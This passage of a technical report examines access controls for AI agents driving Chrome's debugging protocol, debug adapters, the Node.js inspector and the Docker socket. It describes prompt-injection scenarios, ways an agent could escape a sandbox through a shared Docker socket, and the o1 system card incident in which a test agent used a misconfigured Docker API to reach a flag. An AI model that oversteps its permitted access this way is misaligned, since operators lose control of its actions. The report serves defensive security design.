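Google went further with the Gemini-based agent it built into Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that agents have to work across sites, for instance to add a recipe's ingredients to a shopping basket on another site. But an attacker who takes control of an agent that can visit any site can use it to carry data between accounts that the browser would normally keep apart.

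Google's design for Chrome gives each task its own two lists of permitted origins. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. If a page contains a frame, such as an advertisement, from an origin on neither list, Chrome does not show that frame to the model. Data from the permitted sites can therefore go only to the sites where the agent may act, which limits how far a leak can spread.

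An agent might compare prices on a review site and buy from a shop. The review site could be read-only and the shop read-writable. If a comment on the review site contained instructions to post the user's details to a third site, Chrome would have to approve that site before the agent could use it.

Parker wrote in December 2025 that the first version of this design tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected people's tasks before tightening them. In August, Berschadski (2026) described the feature to companies in *Future Mode Part 2* as limiting the agent to origins relevant to its task. That description didn't distinguish between reading and writing, so it is unclear whether the read-only list is now in force.

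Chrome still has to decide which sites are relevant. When the agent's planning model proposes a new origin, a variant of the User Alignment Critic, the separate model that compares actions with the user's goal, checks the origin before Chrome adds it to the set. It also checks a new origin when a page tries to go there without the agent asking. Chrome can enforce the resulting set exactly, but a language model helps choose what is in it, so the set will be too wide if that model wrongly classifies a site as relevant.

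The critic also approves or rejects each action that the planning model proposes, based only on a description of the action. When it rejects an action, it gives the planner feedback, and after repeated failures the planner can hand control back to the user. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner, but argues that its job is simpler.

Some of the other checks follow fixed rules. A web address can itself contain private information, so Chrome allows the model to write only known public addresses. The agent must ask the user before visiting any site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, including banks and medical services. Chrome also asks before it signs in with a saved password. Parker makes a weaker promise about purchases and messages, writing that the agent "will try to" pause for permission or let the user complete the step.

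In June 2026, Google (2026) published advice for developers of other browser agents that separates fixed checks, such as origin limits and user confirmation, from checks that depend on a model, such as critics and classifiers. Chrome's own agent does not fit this division neatly, since a model helps set its origin limits. The advice expects developers to build these protections into their own agents, so they should not assume that Chrome's critic will check a coding agent that connects through the debugging protocol.

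Parker gives no figures for how often these defences stop an attack. Google tests them with automatically generated hostile sites and pays up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a serious breach. This shows that Google treats the limits as a security boundary, whereas Playwright explicitly says that its own lists are not one.

### Why the browser is a better place for the check

The DevTools team member argues that access control was never part of the Chrome DevTools Protocol and that defences have to be placed outside it. They could go on the agent's side of the protocol, in the MCP server or the client, or on the other side, in the browser process, the part of Chrome that manages all the tabs. A check in the browser process comes closer to meeting Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor.

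Chromium's navigation rules are harder to tamper with than restrictions in an MCP server. An MCP server is an ordinary program that often runs under the same account as the agent, and the agent may be able to edit its settings file. Chromium's rules come from the launch options, and the code that holds them has no function for changing them later. A client that connects afterwards can send commands to the browser but cannot use that code to rewrite the rules. This protection requires the operator to control how the browser starts.

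Checks in the browser process also cover more than checks in a wrapper. A wrapper can check only the requests that pass through it, and another client on the same port bypasses it. The browser process takes part in every navigation, whichever client requested it, and is notified of each redirect as it happens. Chromium uses this approach for Chrome's own agent, with a function that checks a tab against a set of allowed origins to determine whether the agent may act there. Alongside this code are further checks for origins and company policies. None of these checks cover network traffic from other programs on the machine, which is why the makers of Chrome's MCP server still recommend an outer sandbox.

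The gain is smaller for the requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify. Chromium's navigation rules are about 200 lines of code, which one programmer could review in an afternoon. But they run inside a browser process that is far too large for anyone to analyse completely, much like the Honeywell 635 supervisor that troubled Anderson. The alignment critic is harder to verify because it is itself a language model.

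A check in the browser also has a disadvantage, because it has the address but not the reason for the visit, whereas the program that runs the agent has the user's request. A fixed list of allowed sites works well for a job that always uses the same three sites. For open-ended work, an operator has to choose between a list so long that it offers little protection and a model that judges relevance case by case and will sometimes be wrong.

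### A faulty wrapper: CVE-2026-53766

Developers knew about and documented most of the gaps described so far. A wrapper can also contain a programming mistake, in which case the operator believes a limit is in place when it is not.

Chrome's MCP server has tools that read and write files, for example to save a screenshot or upload a document to a web page. An operator can restrict these tools to certain folders, called workspace roots. The server may have much wider access to the user's files, so the restriction works only if the server checks each path correctly.

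In June 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-53766 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, recorded that this check was faulty. The server compared the text of a file's path with the permitted folders without first resolving symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file elsewhere. It would therefore accept a link inside a permitted folder that led to a file outside it. The server could then overwrite the outside file, or read it and send it to the open web page, even when the agent's client had declared its folders correctly.

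The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.1.0. The usual fix for this kind of flaw is to work out the file's real location before checking it against the permitted folders.

OSV's *CVE-2026-53766* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, lists five affected releases, including the first stable one, and rates the severity as medium, at 6.1 out of 10. The rating may understate the risk with agents. It assumes no loss of confidentiality, although the same entry describes how a file could reach a web page. It is also lower because an attacker would need access to the machine, which a coding agent usually already has.

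Version 1.1.0 also fixed the flaw recorded in OSV's *CVE-2026-53765* (2026), where the server followed links when it wrote a file for its own bookkeeping. A year earlier, OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) described a similar error, rated high severity, in an MCP server for file access. Links inside the allowed folders could give access to files outside them.

The Chrome DevTools team treats flaws in workspace roots as low severity because the roots are an optional setting, and it recommends an operating-system sandbox to anyone who needs full isolation. This position is consistent, but operators who set the roots presumably wanted them to restrict file access. A sandbox is more reliable when a path contains a link, because the operating system has to follow the link to open the file and can apply the rule to the file itself.

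The server used to allow every path if the client declared no roots. According to Chrome for Developers, it now limits such a client to the system's temporary folder unless the operator adds other folders.

### The interfaces compared

| Interface | Where the check runs | What it covers | Limits its makers state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's debugger interface for extensions | Chrome | The command domains an extension can use | Automatic attachment reaches only immediate child frames |
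| Playwright MCP's origin lists | Playwright's MCP server | Origins the browser may request | Not a security boundary; no effect on redirects |
| URL patterns in Chrome's MCP server | The browser, as the server configures it | Page loads and the files that pages request | Only targets to which the server is attached; not a complete network sandbox |
| Workspace roots in Chrome's MCP server | The MCP server | Files that its tools read and write | Optional; the temporary folder always remains accessible |
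| Chromium's navigation lists | The browser process | New pages and redirects | Only tabs under the control of a protocol session |
| Origin limits in Chrome's own agent | The browser, with a model judging relevance | Sites the agent may read or act on | The first version tracked only sites where the agent may act |
| User Alignment Critic in Chrome's own agent | A separate model | Each action the agent proposes | Less context than the planning model |

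## Debuggers and debug adapters: running code inside another program

A debugger gives a developer control of a running program, much as the Chrome DevTools Protocol gives a client control of a browser. The developer marks a line of source code as a breakpoint, and the program pauses when it reaches that line. During the pause, the developer can view the call stack, which shows the chain of function calls that led to that line, and read the variables in each function. The developer can then run the code one line at a time, change a value or let the program continue.

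A debugger needs the operating system's permission to read and write another program's memory. With that access, it can also make the program run new code. *PEP 768*, a proposal for the Python language (Galindo Salgado, Wozniski and Stojanovic, 2024), explains that the debugger GDB places a few machine instructions in the program's memory, has the program run them and then restores its earlier state. These instructions run with the program's own access to files, network connections and passwords.

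### One protocol for many debuggers

Most programming languages have their own debugger, with its own commands. Weinand (2018), in *New home for the Debug Adapter Protocol*, described how editor developers therefore had to rebuild breakpoints, variable displays and other features for each language. Ten editors and twenty debuggers would need 200 separate connections.

Microsoft addressed this with the Debug Adapter Protocol (DAP), which it developed for its editor Visual Studio Code. The editor sends standard requests, and an intermediate program called a debug adapter translates them into commands for a particular debugger. Connecting the same ten editors and twenty debuggers then takes thirty pieces of work, one for each editor and debugger.

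Weinand illustrates this with GDB. When the user clicks beside a line of code, the editor requests a breakpoint there from the adapter, which registers it with GDB. When the program reaches the line, GDB notifies the adapter, which notifies the editor that the program has stopped. The editor then requests the call stack and displays it. When the user selects a function, the editor requests that function's variables. The editor does not have to use GDB's own commands.

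Other toolmakers have adopted the protocol. LLDB, the debugger of the LLVM compiler project, comes with its own DAP server, and GDB now has built-in support for it. LLDB's *Debug Adapter Protocol* lists Sublime Text, Neovim and Emacs among the editors that support the protocol.

Microsoft's *What is the Debug Adapter Protocol?* describes the exchange that opens a session. The editor sends its name, its language and its file path format, and the adapter lists the optional features it supports. Microsoft calls these features capabilities. They tell the editor which requests will work but don't limit who may make them, unlike the capabilities Hardy proposed, which are unforgeable tickets.

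The editor then asks the adapter to launch a program or to attach to one that is already running. The choice affects what an agent can reach. A newly launched test program may contain only test data, while a running server may have an open connection to the customer database. DAP leaves the details of both requests to each adapter, so an operator who wants to restrict an agent to certain programs has to write that rule for a specific debugger.

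### Why evaluating an expression means running code

Debuggers also let developers type an expression (code that produces a result, such as a price multiplied by a quantity) and see its value. Microsoft's *Debug Adapter Protocol* specification defines an `evaluate` request for this. The expression can use any variable available where the program has paused.

In most languages, an expression can also call a function. In a shop's order system, one function might add up an order's total and another might cancel the order. A developer can type a call to either one into the debugger, which has the program run it and displays the result. If the program has permission to refund customers, a person or agent without that permission can still refund them by typing an expression into the debugger.

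So an agent's tool that accepts arbitrary expressions is not read-only, even if it is named "inspect" and its description mentions only looking at values. Filtering out harmful expressions would be difficult, because whoever writes the filter would have to know what every function in the program does, including the functions it calls, and the program may change every day. Such a filter could hardly meet Anderson's third condition, that a monitor be small enough to verify.

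Even reading a value can run code. Many languages have getters, which look like stored values but are functions that compute a result. A getter might open a file or contact a server. DAP lets an adapter mark a value as "lazy" when fetching it could be slow or have side effects, so that the editor fetches it only when the user asks. The adapter for the Dart language has a setting that controls whether getters run automatically when the editor displays variables.

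DAP separates evaluation from several other operations, which makes it easier to build a limited tool. Requests for the call stack and variables contain no free text. The adapter gives each group of variables a number, and the client requests the contents by that number, so it can only choose from what the adapter has already listed. The numbers expire when the program resumes.

Breakpoints can also involve evaluating expressions. DAP lets developers attach a condition to a breakpoint so that the program stops only when, for example, a quantity is negative. They can also have the program log a message at that line without stopping, and the message can include expressions to evaluate. A breakpoint tool therefore avoids evaluation only if it accepts just a file and a line number, without conditions or log messages.

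An assignment needs the same care, since DAP's set-expression request evaluates the new value before storing it. An editor can label an evaluate request as coming from a mouse hover, a list of watched values or the debugging console. This label helps the adapter choose a suitable response but doesn't make the expression safe.

### Two debugger interfaces for agents

The LLDB project and the software company JetBrains have both built MCP servers that let an agent debug a program, but they divide the work very differently.

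LLDB's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a server with a single tool. The agent supplies a debugger's ID number and a line of text, and LLDB runs the text as though a user had typed it. This design lets the agent use every LLDB command, including any added in future versions, and the model has only one tool description to read. The suggested uses range from finding a half-remembered command to debugging that the agent does entirely on its own.

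Allowing this tool gives the agent the whole debugger. If the operator denies it, the agent can only read the server's descriptions of each debugger and each program loaded in it, such as the program's location and the type of processor it runs on. The agent could then report which programs someone was debugging, but it could not set a breakpoint. To allow only some debugging, the operator would have to write a filter that interprets LLDB's command language, and would then face the same problem as with expressions.

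JetBrains' *Agentic debugging*, the July 2026 help page for its development environment IntelliJ IDEA, lists thirteen debugger tools. They have separate names and descriptions, and a user can switch each one on or off in the settings. Grouped by what they let an agent do, they give an operator these choices:

| Operation | What the agent gains | What a rule on the tool can achieve |
|---|---|---|
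| Start a session | Running a program under the debugger | Allows or prevents starting programs this way, but doesn't select which ones |
| Set and remove breakpoints | Choosing where the program pauses | Useful to allow if the tool accepts only locations |
| Control the session | Stepping, resuming, pausing and stopping | Allows or denies all four together |
| Read threads and call stacks | Seeing how the program reached its present point | Useful to allow for most debugging |
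| Read variables | Seeing the program's data, which may include secrets | Useful to allow where the program has only test data |
| Evaluate an expression | Running code with the program's privileges | Useful to deny |
| Change a variable | Altering what the program does next | Useful to deny |

The most valuable boundary is between reading variables and evaluating expressions. If an operator switches off evaluation and assignment, the agent can still investigate most bugs. Before relying on this, the operator should check whether the breakpoint tool accepts conditions, which JetBrains' help page does not specify.

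The rule's effect also depends on the agent's other tools. A coding agent that can already edit and run the same program gains little from evaluation, because it could put the same function call in a test. The rule matters more when the debugged program has access the agent otherwise lacks, such as a login to a company's payment system.

JetBrains bundles the debugger plugin with IntelliJ IDEA and enables it by default, and an agent gets the debugger tools as soon as the user enables the MCP server. A developer who connects an agent just to format code therefore also gives it a debugger, unless they switch those tools off. The developer can still follow the session in the usual debugging window and take over at any point.

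IntelliJ IDEA 2026.2 also introduced a router mode, which brings the JetBrains design closer to LLDB's. The server offers one universal tool, and the agent loads instructions for individual debugger operations only when it needs them. JetBrains did this to save space in the model's context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. This helps in long sessions, but the mode weakens any permissions an operator has set in the agent's client. A client that approves or blocks tools by name can't distinguish reading a stack from evaluating an expression, because both now go through the same tool. The operator could still inspect each call to see which operation it requests. The IntelliJ settings keep an "Enabled" box beside each debugger tool in this mode, but the help page doesn't explain whether clearing a box withholds that operation from the universal tool.

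### A debugger limited to breakpoints, stacks and named variables

Suppose an operator wants an agent to find bugs without being able to run code of its own choosing through the debugger. The operator could write a narrowing wrapper that holds the DAP connection and offers the agent five operations:

1. Start the one test program that the operator has configured.
2. Set or remove a breakpoint at a given file and line.
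3. Continue, or step to the next line.
4. Return the call stack.
5. Return the value of a named variable.

The wrapper writes every DAP request itself. It takes a file, a line number or a name from the agent and never passes on text for the debugger to evaluate. When the agent asks for a variable, the wrapper looks for that exact name in the list the adapter returned for the paused function, and refuses if the name is missing. It shows lazy values as unread, and the operator turns off any adapter setting that runs getters automatically.

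JetBrains' help page describes a bug that an agent can diagnose with this tool. A veterinary clinic's program should prevent an owner from registering two pets with the same name, but it accepts a second name that differs only in capitalization. The agent sets a breakpoint in the function that looks for an existing pet, then starts a test that adds "bella" to an owner who already has "Bella". When the program pauses, the call stack shows that the duplicate check called this function, and the two variables in the comparison contain "bella" and "Bella". The agent steps forward one line and sees the program continue as if it had found no match. It can now report that the comparison is case-sensitive and suggest a fix.

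The same method works for many other bugs, including wrong or missing values and functions that run in an unexpected order. The limited tool is slower when the fault is rare. If a program imports 500 pets and only the 437th causes an error, it stops once for a developer with a conditional breakpoint but 437 times with the limited tool. An agent that has to make a call at each stop may well give up or lose track.

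The wrapper can recover some of this. It could offer an operation that continues until a named variable equals a given piece of text. At each stop, the wrapper would read the variable and compare it with the text in its own code, so the debugger would evaluate nothing. The program would still pause 437 times, but the agent would make only one call.

Other losses are harder to make up. The agent can't call the comparison function with a different name to test its theory, or change "bella" to "Bella" during the pause to see whether the rest of the check works. It has to edit the source and run the program again, which is a minor nuisance when the run takes two seconds but a serious one when it takes ten minutes to reach the fault. It also can't see values that only a getter can supply, which in some programs include much of the interesting data. A developer can still use these features by hand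 in an ordinary debugger.

The tool can still do harm. When the agent resumes the program, the program does whatever it normally does, so a test that sends real emails will send them. A variable may contain a password or a customer's address, which goes to the model. It may also contain a stranger's text with a prompt injection in it. The wrapper prevents the agent from adding code to the program, but the operator has to deal with the other risks by choosing a test program with invented data and no live accounts.

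### Two repaired flaws in Node.js

A wrapper like this one doesn't close the program's own debugging port if one is open. The Node.js debugger, called the inspector, had two flaws of different kinds that show how much its security depends on the surrounding checks.

The first, CVE-2018-7160, let a malicious website connect to the inspector. Vagg (2018), in *March 2018 Security Releases*, explained that the site only had to be open in a browser on the same computer, or on another computer that could reach the Node.js program over the network. The site could then run any code with that program's privileges. Node.js had relied on the browser's rule that keeps one site from reading another's data. But browsers apply that rule to site names, and the owner of a name decides which machine it refers to. An attacker could point their site's name at the debugger's machine, and the browser would treat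 the debugger as part of the attacker's site. The browser was a confused deputy, because the website used the browser's access to reach a debugger it could not reach itself.

The developers fixed the flaw by making the inspector check the name the browser had used to connect. A connection must use either a numeric address or one of the standard names for the local machine. This check, which is still in place today, meant that some users could no longer debug a remote computer by its name and had to use its numeric address or an encrypted tunnel. The project would normally save a change that disrupts how people work for a major version, but Vagg said this one would go into every affected release line as a security fix. Red Hat's *CVE-2018-7160 nodejs* (2018) lists the fixed versions as 6.14.0, 8.11.0 and 9.10.0.

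Node.js rated the flaw high severity because an attacker could run code, while Red Hat rated it medium. Vagg expected the impact to be limited mostly to development machines, but some AI agents work on those machines.

The second flaw, CVE-2023-30587, affected the experimental permission system introduced in Node.js 20, which let developers restrict what a program could do, for example by denying it access to certain files. Gonzaga (2023), in *Tuesday June 20 2023 Security Releases*, reported that a program could bypass those restrictions with the built-in inspector module. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-30587* (2024), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, classes the flaw as improper access control. The inspector ran in the same process as the permission system and could alter the internal state on which the restrictions depended, so the permission system was not tamper-proof in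 Anderson's sense.

Node.js also rated this flaw high severity and fixed it in the June 2023 release, along with four other flaws in the permission system. Few people were exposed, because the system was experimental and developers had to switch it on. The faulty code also first appeared in the version 20 series, according to Debian's *CVE-2023-30587*.

Node.js's permission system is now stable and restricts the inspector by default, according to *Permissions*, the documentation for version 26.14.0. A developer who needs the inspector can grant it separately. An audit mode reports what the rules would have blocked without blocking it, so a developer can find out whether an application uses the inspector before denying it.

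The Node.js project compares its permission system to a seat belt that stops trusted code from doing damage by accident, with no guarantee against malicious code. The inspector permission covers only a process's own debugger. The project leaves the protection of other processes' debuggers to the operating system, and recommends running restricted programs under a different user account or in a separate sandbox. For an operator with an agent, the permission system is therefore a reasonable guard against mistakes in code the agent has written, but a poor choice as the only barrier around code that may follow an attacker's instructions.

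### Removing or limiting the debugging interface

Operators can avoid many of these difficulties by removing the debugger from programs that nobody needs to debug. Node.js has an option that prevents other processes from turning on a running program's inspector by sending it a signal. Electron, Linux and Python offer broader controls, which act at different points.

Many desktop applications use Electron, a framework that combines Chromium and Node.js, so they inherit the Node.js inspector. Electron has switches called fuses, which developers set when they package an application for release. One fuse makes the application ignore requests to start the inspector, both at launch and while it is running. The inspector is available by default, although the Electron project says most applications can safely disable it.

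A fuse is harder to reverse than an ordinary setting because it is part of the application file. An agent that can edit the user's configuration files therefore can't restore the inspector by changing a preference. The developer sets the fuse before signing the application, so if the operating system checks signatures, it can detect a later change to the file and refuse to run it. Each developer decides whether to disable the inspector this way, so a user can't assume that every Electron application has done so.

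**Linux.** On a traditional Linux system, a debugger can attach to almost any program that the same user is running. Yama, an optional security component of the kernel, can restrict this. The kernel documentation page *Yama* illustrates the danger with a compromised chat program that attaches to the user's browser or remote login sessions and takes their passwords. An agent running under a developer's account would have the same access.

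An administrator can choose among four levels, from least to most restrictive. The first keeps the traditional behaviour. The second lets a debugger attach only to programs that it started, directly or through other programs, unless a program has named another process as its permitted debugger, as browser crash reporters require. The third allows only processes with a special administrative privilege to attach. The fourth forbids attachment altogether, and nobody can change the setting again until the system restarts.

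The second level suits a coding agent. The agent can start a test program under a debugger and examine it fully, but the debugger can't attach to the developer's browser or password manager. The developer needs administrator rights to attach to a program that is already running. Yama limits only the operating system's own debugging facility, so the operator still has to deal separately with any program that opens a debugging port.

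**Python.** Python 3.14 added an official way to attach to a running Python program. *PEP 768*, by Galindo Salgado and colleagues, proposed it. Earlier tools used GDB or LLDB to force code into the program at an arbitrary moment, which could crash the program if Python was allocating memory at the time. Now a tool writes a request into the program's memory, and Python runs the requested file when it next reaches a safe point.

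Galindo Salgado and colleagues argue that this creates no new security problem, because a tool must already have permission to write to the program's memory, and anyone with that permission could run code through GDB. This argument and a similar one on the GDB mailing list are right about privilege. But an agent may have that permission only because of the account it runs under, and a simpler, more reliable tool makes the permission easier to use.

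Python raises an audit event before it runs the file, and an administrator can install a hook that records the event or blocks the code. This lets a company keep live debugging available while recording each use.

Operators who don't need the feature can turn it off. Python's *Remote debugging attachment protocol* lists three ways: an environment variable set before Python starts, a start-up option, and a build option that leaves the feature out of Python. Only the original proposal described these switches until CPython's *gh-143993* added them to the main documentation.

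Python presents the switch as an extra layer of defence for hardened or sandboxed systems where no debugging is expected. It doesn't affect GDB or other debuggers that work through the operating system, so on Linux it makes sense to combine it with Yama. Turning the feature off makes faults in a live service harder to investigate. The EuroPython talk *The coolest feature in Python 3.14* (2026) promised to show how the interface and a DAP debugger together give developers a full editor's debugging tools on a program they can't restart. A team that has disabled the feature on its servers would have to restart the program to debug it this way, and may lose the fault it was trying to examine.

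## The Docker socket and the Kubernetes API

A debugger gives its client control of one running program. A container engine starts programs and controls which of the machine's files, networks and devices each one can use. A client with unrestricted access to the engine can therefore usually take control of the whole machine. Docker is the engine most developers use first, and Kubernetes does similar work across many machines.

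### Containers and the Docker daemon

A container is one or more ordinary processes to which the Linux kernel gives a restricted view of the machine. Docker Engine's security guide describes the two kernel features that do this. Namespaces hide outside processes from those in the container and give the container its own network connections. Control groups limit its share of memory, processor time and disk traffic, so that one container can't exhaust the machine. A container shares the kernel of its host, the machine it runs on, while a virtual machine has its own.

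Docker also limits root, the Linux administrator account, inside a container. Linux divides root's powers into separate units, and Docker withholds most of them by default. For example, a program running as root in a container normally can't load code into the kernel. Docker considers containers quite secure with these defaults, especially if the programs inside run as ordinary users.

These limits apply to programs inside containers but not to the Docker daemon, the background service that sets the containers up. The daemon downloads images (packaged sets of files from which containers start), creates containers, connects them to networks and shares folders with them. It runs as root unless someone installs it in rootless mode. The docker command that developers type is only a client, which sends a request to the daemon and prints the reply.

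Docker usually receives requests through a Unix socket, a connection point for programs on the same machine that appears as a file in the file system. File permissions determine which accounts can connect. Early versions of Docker listened on a local network port instead, but Docker switched to a socket in version 0.5.2 because a malicious website could send requests to that port through the user's browser. Node.js fixed a similar weakness in its inspector in 2018.

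### Why access to the socket amounts to root

Docker's *Access authorization plugin* calls the default authorization model "all or nothing", because any user who can reach the daemon can run any command. A client can start a container that shares any folder on the host, including the host's entire file system, and Docker does not limit what the container may do there. The daemon does this as root, whatever account the client runs under. Docker therefore tells administrators to let only trusted users control the daemon.

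This requires no bug in the daemon and no trickery, because the daemon never checks a request against the caller's own rights. Like the supervisor on Anderson's Honeywell 635, it works outside the limits on the program that calls it. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026), a developer's account of one resulting mistake, compares membership in the group that can use the socket to having administrator rights without a password.

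### A read-only socket still accepts commands

Mounting the Docker socket read-only in a container doesn't stop a program there from changing Docker's state, though some operators expect it to. The setting protects the socket's entry in the file system, so a program can't delete the entry or change its permissions. The program can still connect to the socket and send requests, because the setting doesn't affect what passes over the connection. The instructions for *docker-socket-protector*, a program that filters Docker requests, include the same warning.

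Bolting a telephone to the wall has a similar effect, since nobody can take it away but anyone can still make a call.

Arch Linux's *UNIX(7)*, a page of the Linux manual, states that connecting to a Unix socket such as Docker's requires write permission on it. An operator can therefore stop an agent's account from connecting to the daemon through the socket by withholding that permission, but can't use it to allow some requests and refuse others.

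Datadog's *Containers should not mount the Docker socket docker.sock inside them* describes an automatic compliance check that fails a container with a read-only socket, because such a mount "still allows every call of the API". The check also fails a container that shares one of the folders where the socket is normally located, but it passes Datadog's own monitoring containers.

### Why operators share the socket with coding agents

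An agent that changes a web application has to test its work, and the tests may need a database. Many projects normally start one with a Docker command, which fails if the agent can't reach the Docker daemon. Docker lists several other kinds of tools that need the socket, including test frameworks that create temporary containers, build tools and automated pipelines that prepare software for release.

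A sandboxed agent can't run the project's tests unless its operator gives it access to the Docker socket, but that access also lets the agent use a root process outside the sandbox to do what the sandbox forbids. AkitaOnRails recommends Kaniko and Buildah for building images because neither requires the socket, but they don't help an agent that has to start a database.

ai-jail, developed by AkitaOnRails, is a sandbox for coding agents that hides the user's home folder, blocks chosen paths and applies several kernel restrictions. Up to the 1.15 series, it also shared the Docker socket with the agent whenever the host had one, without warning the user or asking first. The documentation explained that this "favors usability".

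In July 2026 a user called mdindoffer reported that an agent could use the shared Docker socket to gain root access on the host. Two stricter modes of the sandbox had never shared the socket. AkitaOnRails confirmed the report and released version 1.16.0 the same day. The sandbox now shares the socket only if the user asks for it, and warns at launch that this amounts to giving the agent root on the host. Otherwise, a status display lists Docker as disabled by default.

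ai-jail's other restrictions confined the agent's process as intended, but the daemon would have carried out the action elsewhere. AkitaOnRails reports no case in which an agent used this access. Documentation is a poor safeguard because even the people who write a warning can underrate it. The developer had already called the sharing dangerous in the documentation and had pointed viewers to the underlying weakness in a 2023 video on containers, but still shipped it as the default. The developer now calls that a design mistake.

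The new version changes only the default. A project that opts in gives its agent as much authority as before, and AkitaOnRails says some of the developer's own projects need to opt in. mdindoffer also proposed a more thorough fix, a filter that would let the agent share a folder with a new container only if the agent could already write to that folder. AkitaOnRails is considering the filter for a later release.

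In a 2024 incident, an agent had access to a container engine by mistake. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, published that September, reports the incident, which happened during safety tests of the company's first reasoning models. The agent was attempting capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which it has to find a piece of text hidden in deliberately vulnerable software. It ran on a version of o1-preview without the safety training that OpenAI gave the released model.

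During one attempt, a bug prevented the container holding the vulnerable software from starting, so the agent could not complete the challenge as designed. A misconfiguration let the agent reach the test machine's Docker API, which it found and used to obtain the hidden text.

OpenAI judged the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects of its models, but also wrote that the example reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with different goals tend to seek the same means, such as access and resources. In OpenAI's account, the model gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way. The test system stayed secure because its designers had not relied on Docker's isolation or on the virtual machine around it.

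Both judgements seem fair. The agent had hacking tools and an instruction to break into something, so a single attempt can't show how often an agent would do the same during ordinary programming. However, an obstacle and an open interface were enough to prompt the attempt, without an attacker or injected text. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024), which covers the finished o1, reports that the company did not see this behaviour again in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI has replaced these models several times since, and the case is now mainly of historical interest.

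According to Docker's security guide, the daemon now fails at startup if an operator tries to offer the API over a network without encryption. Docker requires operators to protect a network API with certificates, and it warns that a firewall that blocks other machines may still leave the API open to containers on the same host.

### Running the daemon without root

Clients can't gain root authority through a Docker daemon that doesn't have it. Docker's *Rootless mode* describes how an ordinary user can run the daemon and its containers inside a user namespace, a kernel feature that lets an account appear as root within a limited area while remaining an ordinary account outside it. Installation doesn't need root privileges either if certain helper programs are already present.

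An older Docker option that sounds similar maps root inside a container to an ordinary account on the host, which limits the damage if a program breaks out. The daemon still runs as root, though, so the option doesn't protect against a client with access to the socket. Docker leaves it off by default, which AkitaOnRails attributes to images and stored data that assume real root.

In rootless mode, the kernel limits the daemon to what the user's account can do, whatever a client requests, so Docker's own code doesn't have to recognise dangerous requests. An agent with access to the socket can still do anything that user can do, including reading private files and replacing the keys for remote logins. On a developer's laptop, that account may hold most of what needs protecting. The protection is much better if the operator runs the rootless daemon under a separate account for the agent.

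Docker's *Troubleshooting* lists the features that rootless mode lacks, including some kinds of storage and AppArmor, a Linux system for restricting individual programs. Networking is also generally slower. Since version 29.5, users can avoid the slowdown by letting a container share the host's network, but Docker cautions that this may be undesirable for security. An operator also has to switch off the original root daemon, because installing a rootless one doesn't stop it.

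Podman, a container engine from Red Hat, has run without a central daemon or root by default since 2018. AkitaOnRails prefers its design but finds that some test frameworks and editor plugins behave differently with it, and that complicated multi-container projects are hard to move. Most tutorials and build systems still assume the root daemon, which partly explains why operators keep using it.

### Filtering proxies

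A filtering proxy narrows an agent's access to Docker. It holds the real socket, gives the agent a substitute and forwards only the requests that match its rules. AkitaOnRails names two such proxies, from wollomatic and Tecnativa, which allow requests only to listed API addresses. Another, docker-socket-protector, organises its rules into profiles and can record the requests a tool makes during normal work. An operator can then turn that record into a profile.

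The proxy's rules work well for a monitoring program that needs only a list of containers, since the proxy can refuse every other request. But the Docker API does not neatly separate harmless requests from sensitive ones. A request that retrieves a container's labels also returns its environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. A rule that allows all reads and blocks all writes is therefore too permissive for an agent that shouldn't see secrets.

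If an agent starts test databases, the proxy must also let it create containers. The body of each creation request specifies whether the new container will share a harmless project folder or the host's whole disk. A useful filter therefore has to read the body as well as the address, and check each setting that could give the container authority over the host. New versions of Docker can add such settings, so a filter that blocks only known dangers may let a new one through. Accepting only known settings avoids this, but the filter will sometimes break after an upgrade.

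Most of these proxies also identify a client by the route it connects through, because ordinary containers don't present credentials. If an agent and a monitoring program use the same proxy, they get the same permissions. An operator who wants different rules for them has to run two proxies and make sure that neither client can reach the original socket.

### Authorization plugins and a filter that failed twice

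Docker can also apply rules inside the daemon through an authorization plugin, a separate component that approves or refuses each request. If an administrator installs several, all of them must approve. A plugin is harder to bypass than a proxy because the daemon consults it no matter how the client connected.

According to the documentation, the daemon sends a plugin the user's name, the authentication method, the request's address, most of its headers and, for text and JSON, its body. When the connection uses certificates, Docker takes the user's name from the client's certificate, so an operator can set separate rules for a developer and an agent by issuing them different certificates. If a request opens a continuing connection, such as an interactive session in a container, the plugin checks only the opening request and does not receive the data that follows. An operator who allows interactive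 sessions therefore trusts the agent with whatever it does in them.

In July 2024, Docker disclosed a flaw in this arrangement, CVE-2024-41110, that could cause the daemon to send a plugin a request without its body. The plugin might then approve a request it would have refused if it had seen the body, and the client could gain privileges that the administrator had meant to withhold. Because the fault was in the daemon, this could happen even if the plugin's rules were correct.

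Someone discovered the flaw in 2018, and Docker fixed it in January 2019. The developers then left the fix out of version 19.03 and later versions, and nobody noticed until April 2024. Docker released patches that July. In March 2026 another advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2026-34040* (2026), reported that the fix had been incomplete and linked to a corrected release, 29.3.1. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34040*, the later flaw was of the same kind because a plugin could again receive a request without its body.

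Both advisories rate the likelihood of an attack as low, and neither flaw affects people who don't use plugins, though those people have no filter in the first place. The second advisory concerns only plugins that inspect the request body, but a plugin needs the body to find out which folders a container would share, so the flaws affect the most useful plugins. Docker advises anyone who can't update to restrict the API to trusted parties, which for most agents means not giving them access.

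A plugin can partly protect itself by refusing any request that arrives without the body it expects. Docker notes that the 2024 flaw could lead to a wrong approval if the plugin did not refuse by default. Any filter for an agent should follow the same rule, since an agent can usually cope with a mistaken refusal.

Few people seem to use plugins in any case. AkitaOnRails finds them annoying to set up and has seen only a handful of installations.

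### Docker Desktop's limits on socket commands

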